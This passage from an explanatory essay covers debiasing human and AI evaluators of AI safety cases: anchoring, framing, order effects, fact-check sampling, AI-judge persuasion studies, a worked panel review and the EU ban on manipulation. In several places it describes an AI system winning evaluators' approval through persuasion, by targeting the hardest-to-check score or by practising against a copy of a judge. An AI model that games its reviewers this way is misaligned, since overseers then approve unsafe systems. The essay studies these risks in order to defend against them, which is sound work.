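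It is less clear that a rival number can cancel an anchor. In the studies that Bystranowski and colleagues combined, a second number from the other side was associated with weaker anchoring when researchers compared an anchor with no anchor (0.40, against 0.63 without the second number), but with stronger anchoring when they compared high anchors with low ones (1.18 against 0.84). Few studies tested a second number. The opponent may also be anchored. Englich reports that defence lawyers' recommendations moved towards the prosecutor's demand without the lawyers realising it, and suggests that the defence should speak first. A critic of an AI system's argument should likewise settle on a figure before reading the system's.

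Equivalence framing has a simpler remedy, which is to give both descriptions, such as "passed 97% of tests and failed 3%". This takes almost no effort, but DeKay and Dou found that it removes only part of the effect. It doesn't work for emphasis framing, because there is no fixed list of the other things a writer could have stressed.

Editing every argument to the same length and style should weaken cues such as jargon and polish, but the evidence for this is indirect. AI systems lost their lead over coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the length and speed of the systems' arguments, but that doesn't show whether listeners' judgements became more accurate. Editors should keep any wording that reflects the AI system's real confidence, because such wording helped readers in the study by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues. Editing takes time, and an editor may cut a good reason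 by mistake.

Evaluators also need to give their answers in the same format. Judges studied by Rachlinski and colleagues gave shorter sentences when they had to state them in months instead of years, so two reviewers may disagree about a risk partly because their forms use different units.

The order in which evaluators see cases can greatly affect their judgments, and it is easy to balance. Rachlinski and colleagues asked American military judges to sentence two unrelated defendants. The judges gave an average of 8.5 years for manslaughter if they sentenced that case first, but 6.7 if they had just sentenced someone for making a threat with an unloaded gun. They gave 1.2 years for the threat when it came first and 1.6 when it came second. Among judges in Arizona and the Netherlands, order affected only the sentence for the lesser crime. Order could also influence reviewers who assess several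 AI systems in a row, so each reviewer should see the systems in a different order.

Scoring claims separately before giving an overall verdict should make one vivid detail less likely to sway the whole judgement. It also shows how much a long argument relies on every step being true. Liu and colleagues suggest that judges of AI debates could rate the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before choosing a winner. They did not test this, but they note that similar checklists have made real judges' decisions more consistent, which doesn't necessarily mean the decisions were more accurate.

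The detective debates offer a hint that directing attention to the right evidence would help. Of the participants who based their verdict mainly on physical evidence, 77% were right, compared with 46% of those who gave other reasons. But nearly all of the first group had read one of the two easier stories. In the easiest, about a missing quarterback, that group did slightly worse than the others (63% against 76%), though the samples were small. Separate scoring takes time and covers only the claims on the scoresheet. Before reading the argument, evaluators should therefore list the evidence they would need, because otherwise the argument's author will in effect choose which evidence they consider.

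Adding judges to a panel reduces random error but not a bias they all share. Showing them different versions of the same report can reduce that bias. Suppose the report's original style raises estimates by *b* points, and half of the panel reads a plain version instead. The style then raises the panel's average by only *b*/2, and the gap between the two halves gives an estimate of *b*. This estimate is imprecise for small panels. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the gap has a standard error of about 13 points with nine members and 4 points with 100, but expert reviewers are expensive. Members also have to give their estimates before they talk to each other.

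Outside fact-checkers can protect evaluators from false claims about subjects the evaluators don't know. To save work, they can check a random sample of claims instead of all of them. If 10% of the claims in a long report are false, a sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one false claim. If only 2% are false, the same chance requires a sample of 149. Checkers who look only at individual claims will miss a misleading selection of true ones, so they also need a complete list of the tests that the developer ran.

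### Would an AI judge do better?

An AI judge doesn't get tired and can easily read the same debate in both orders. But AI judges have biases too, some of which people share. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested 16 language models, all now old, as judges of other models' answers and found signs of bias in about 40% of comparisons. Among other things, they tested whether judges preferred longer answers, their own answers or answers in a particular position. They also tested whether judges were swayed by an invented statistic, such as a claim that 85% of people preferred one answer.

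Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, added persuasive language to otherwise identical mathematics solutions, using seven techniques that included flattery, pity and appeals to authority. The wording around a solution shouldn't affect its grade, but AI judges scored wrong solutions up to 8% higher on average when the persuasive language was added. Combining techniques increased the bias. Larger models were not much more resistant, and instructions meant to counter the persuasion did not remove its effect.

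A panel of AI judges helps only if its members make different mistakes. In *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), 16 small language models judged answers to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. The best were right about 89% of the time. If three such judges made mistakes independently, a majority would be right almost 97% of the time. But majority voting improved accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points, so the judges' mistakes must have overlapped heavily. One likely reason is that the five most accurate judges came from two model families. Some of the shared mistakes may also have been errors in the automatic scoring, which would count against every judge at once. Debate among the judges made them less accurate.

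The best of these judges did resist instructions to adopt a different attitude, such as being strict or lenient. Their accuracy changed by no more than 0.55 points. However, Laddha and colleagues had given them the correct answer to compare with each solution, which nobody can do for a judge of a safety case.

An AI judge is more promising as a second check alongside people, if its mistakes differ from theirs. Suppose a human panel and an AI judge each approve 30% of unsafe systems and 90% of safe ones. If their mistakes are independent, requiring both to approve cuts the share of unsafe systems approved from 30% to 9%, but raises the share of safe systems rejected from 10% to 19%. If they make the same mistakes, the second check changes nothing. Even if their mistakes differ at first, a system that can practise against a copy of the AI judge may learn to win its approval.

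### A panel reviews an AI-written safety case

Suppose a company wants to release an AI agent that pays invoices for other businesses. An AI system has written an 80-page case for releasing it, which puts the risk of a serious failure in the first year at 2%. Nine reviewers must estimate the risk, and the company will release the agent if their estimate is below 5%. With invented figures, the review might go like this:

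1. Before they see the case, the reviewers read a short description of the agent and the failure records of comparable systems, which an outside body has chosen. Each reviewer writes down a first estimate of the risk and a list of the evidence a good case would need. The median estimate is 12%.
2. An outside critic also records an estimate, then reads the case and writes a reply. An editor who has no vote removes the 2% figure from the reviewers' copies, gives the failure rate beside every pass rate, cuts repeated claims, and edits the case and the reply to the same length and style.
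3. Fact-checkers compare 30 randomly chosen claims with the developer's logs and ask for a list of all the tests. They find two false claims and 12 tests that the case left out. The editor corrects the claims and adds the missing results.
4. The reviewers work alone. Five read the case first and four read the critic's reply first. Each then gives the probability of every step in the argument, assuming that the earlier steps are true. The median scores are 0.95 that the tests cover real situations, 0.97 that the graders scored them correctly, 0.85 that the agent will behave in use as it did in the tests, 0.90 that a monitor will catch the remaining failures, and 0.95 that staff will respond in time.
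5. The chair multiplies these scores, which gives a probability of 0.67 that the whole argument holds. If it holds, the risk is 2%. If it doesn't, the best guide is the panel's first estimate of 12%. The combined estimate is therefore 0.67 × 2% + 0.33 × 12%, or 5.3%.
6. The reviewers discuss the result and may change their scores, but the chair keeps the originals, so that anyone can see what the discussion changed.

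The panel narrowly rejects an agent that a trusting reader would have approved, but small changes would reverse the decision. If the first estimate were 10% instead of 12%, the combined figure would be 4.6%, so the outside body's choice of comparable systems may have decided the outcome. The reviewers' first estimates might also be too low if they had already seen the company's publicity.

The score of 0.85 is the hardest to check, because no log shows how the agent will behave after release. If a persuasive passage raised that score to 0.95, the combined estimate would fall to 4.5% and the company would release the agent. An AI system optimizing for approval, or trained on earlier panels' decisions, would gain most by targeting this score. Balancing the order wouldn't reveal the problem, and fact-checkers wouldn't either if every statement in the passage were true.

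The company could measure how often its panels catch faults by including old cases with known faults, without telling the reviewers which cases these are. That would also give reviewers the feedback they usually lack. But a precise estimate requires many cases. If a panel caught the fault in 16 out of 20, its estimated success rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 94%. The result would also apply only to faults like those in the old cases, which someone had eventually found.

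### The European ban on manipulative techniques

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. An answer that wins over a rater with jargon would seldom meet all these conditions, even if thousands of such choices together made a model less honest. The Act does cover a technique's effects as well as its objective, which matters because training can produce manipulation that nobody planned. But it is hard to show what an evaluator would otherwise have decided. Liu and colleagues needed 369 participants and stories with known culprits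 to detect an average effect, and they still couldn't say which verdicts the styles had changed. The Act also exempts most research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, which is when raters do much of their work and reviewers decide whether a new system is safe to release.
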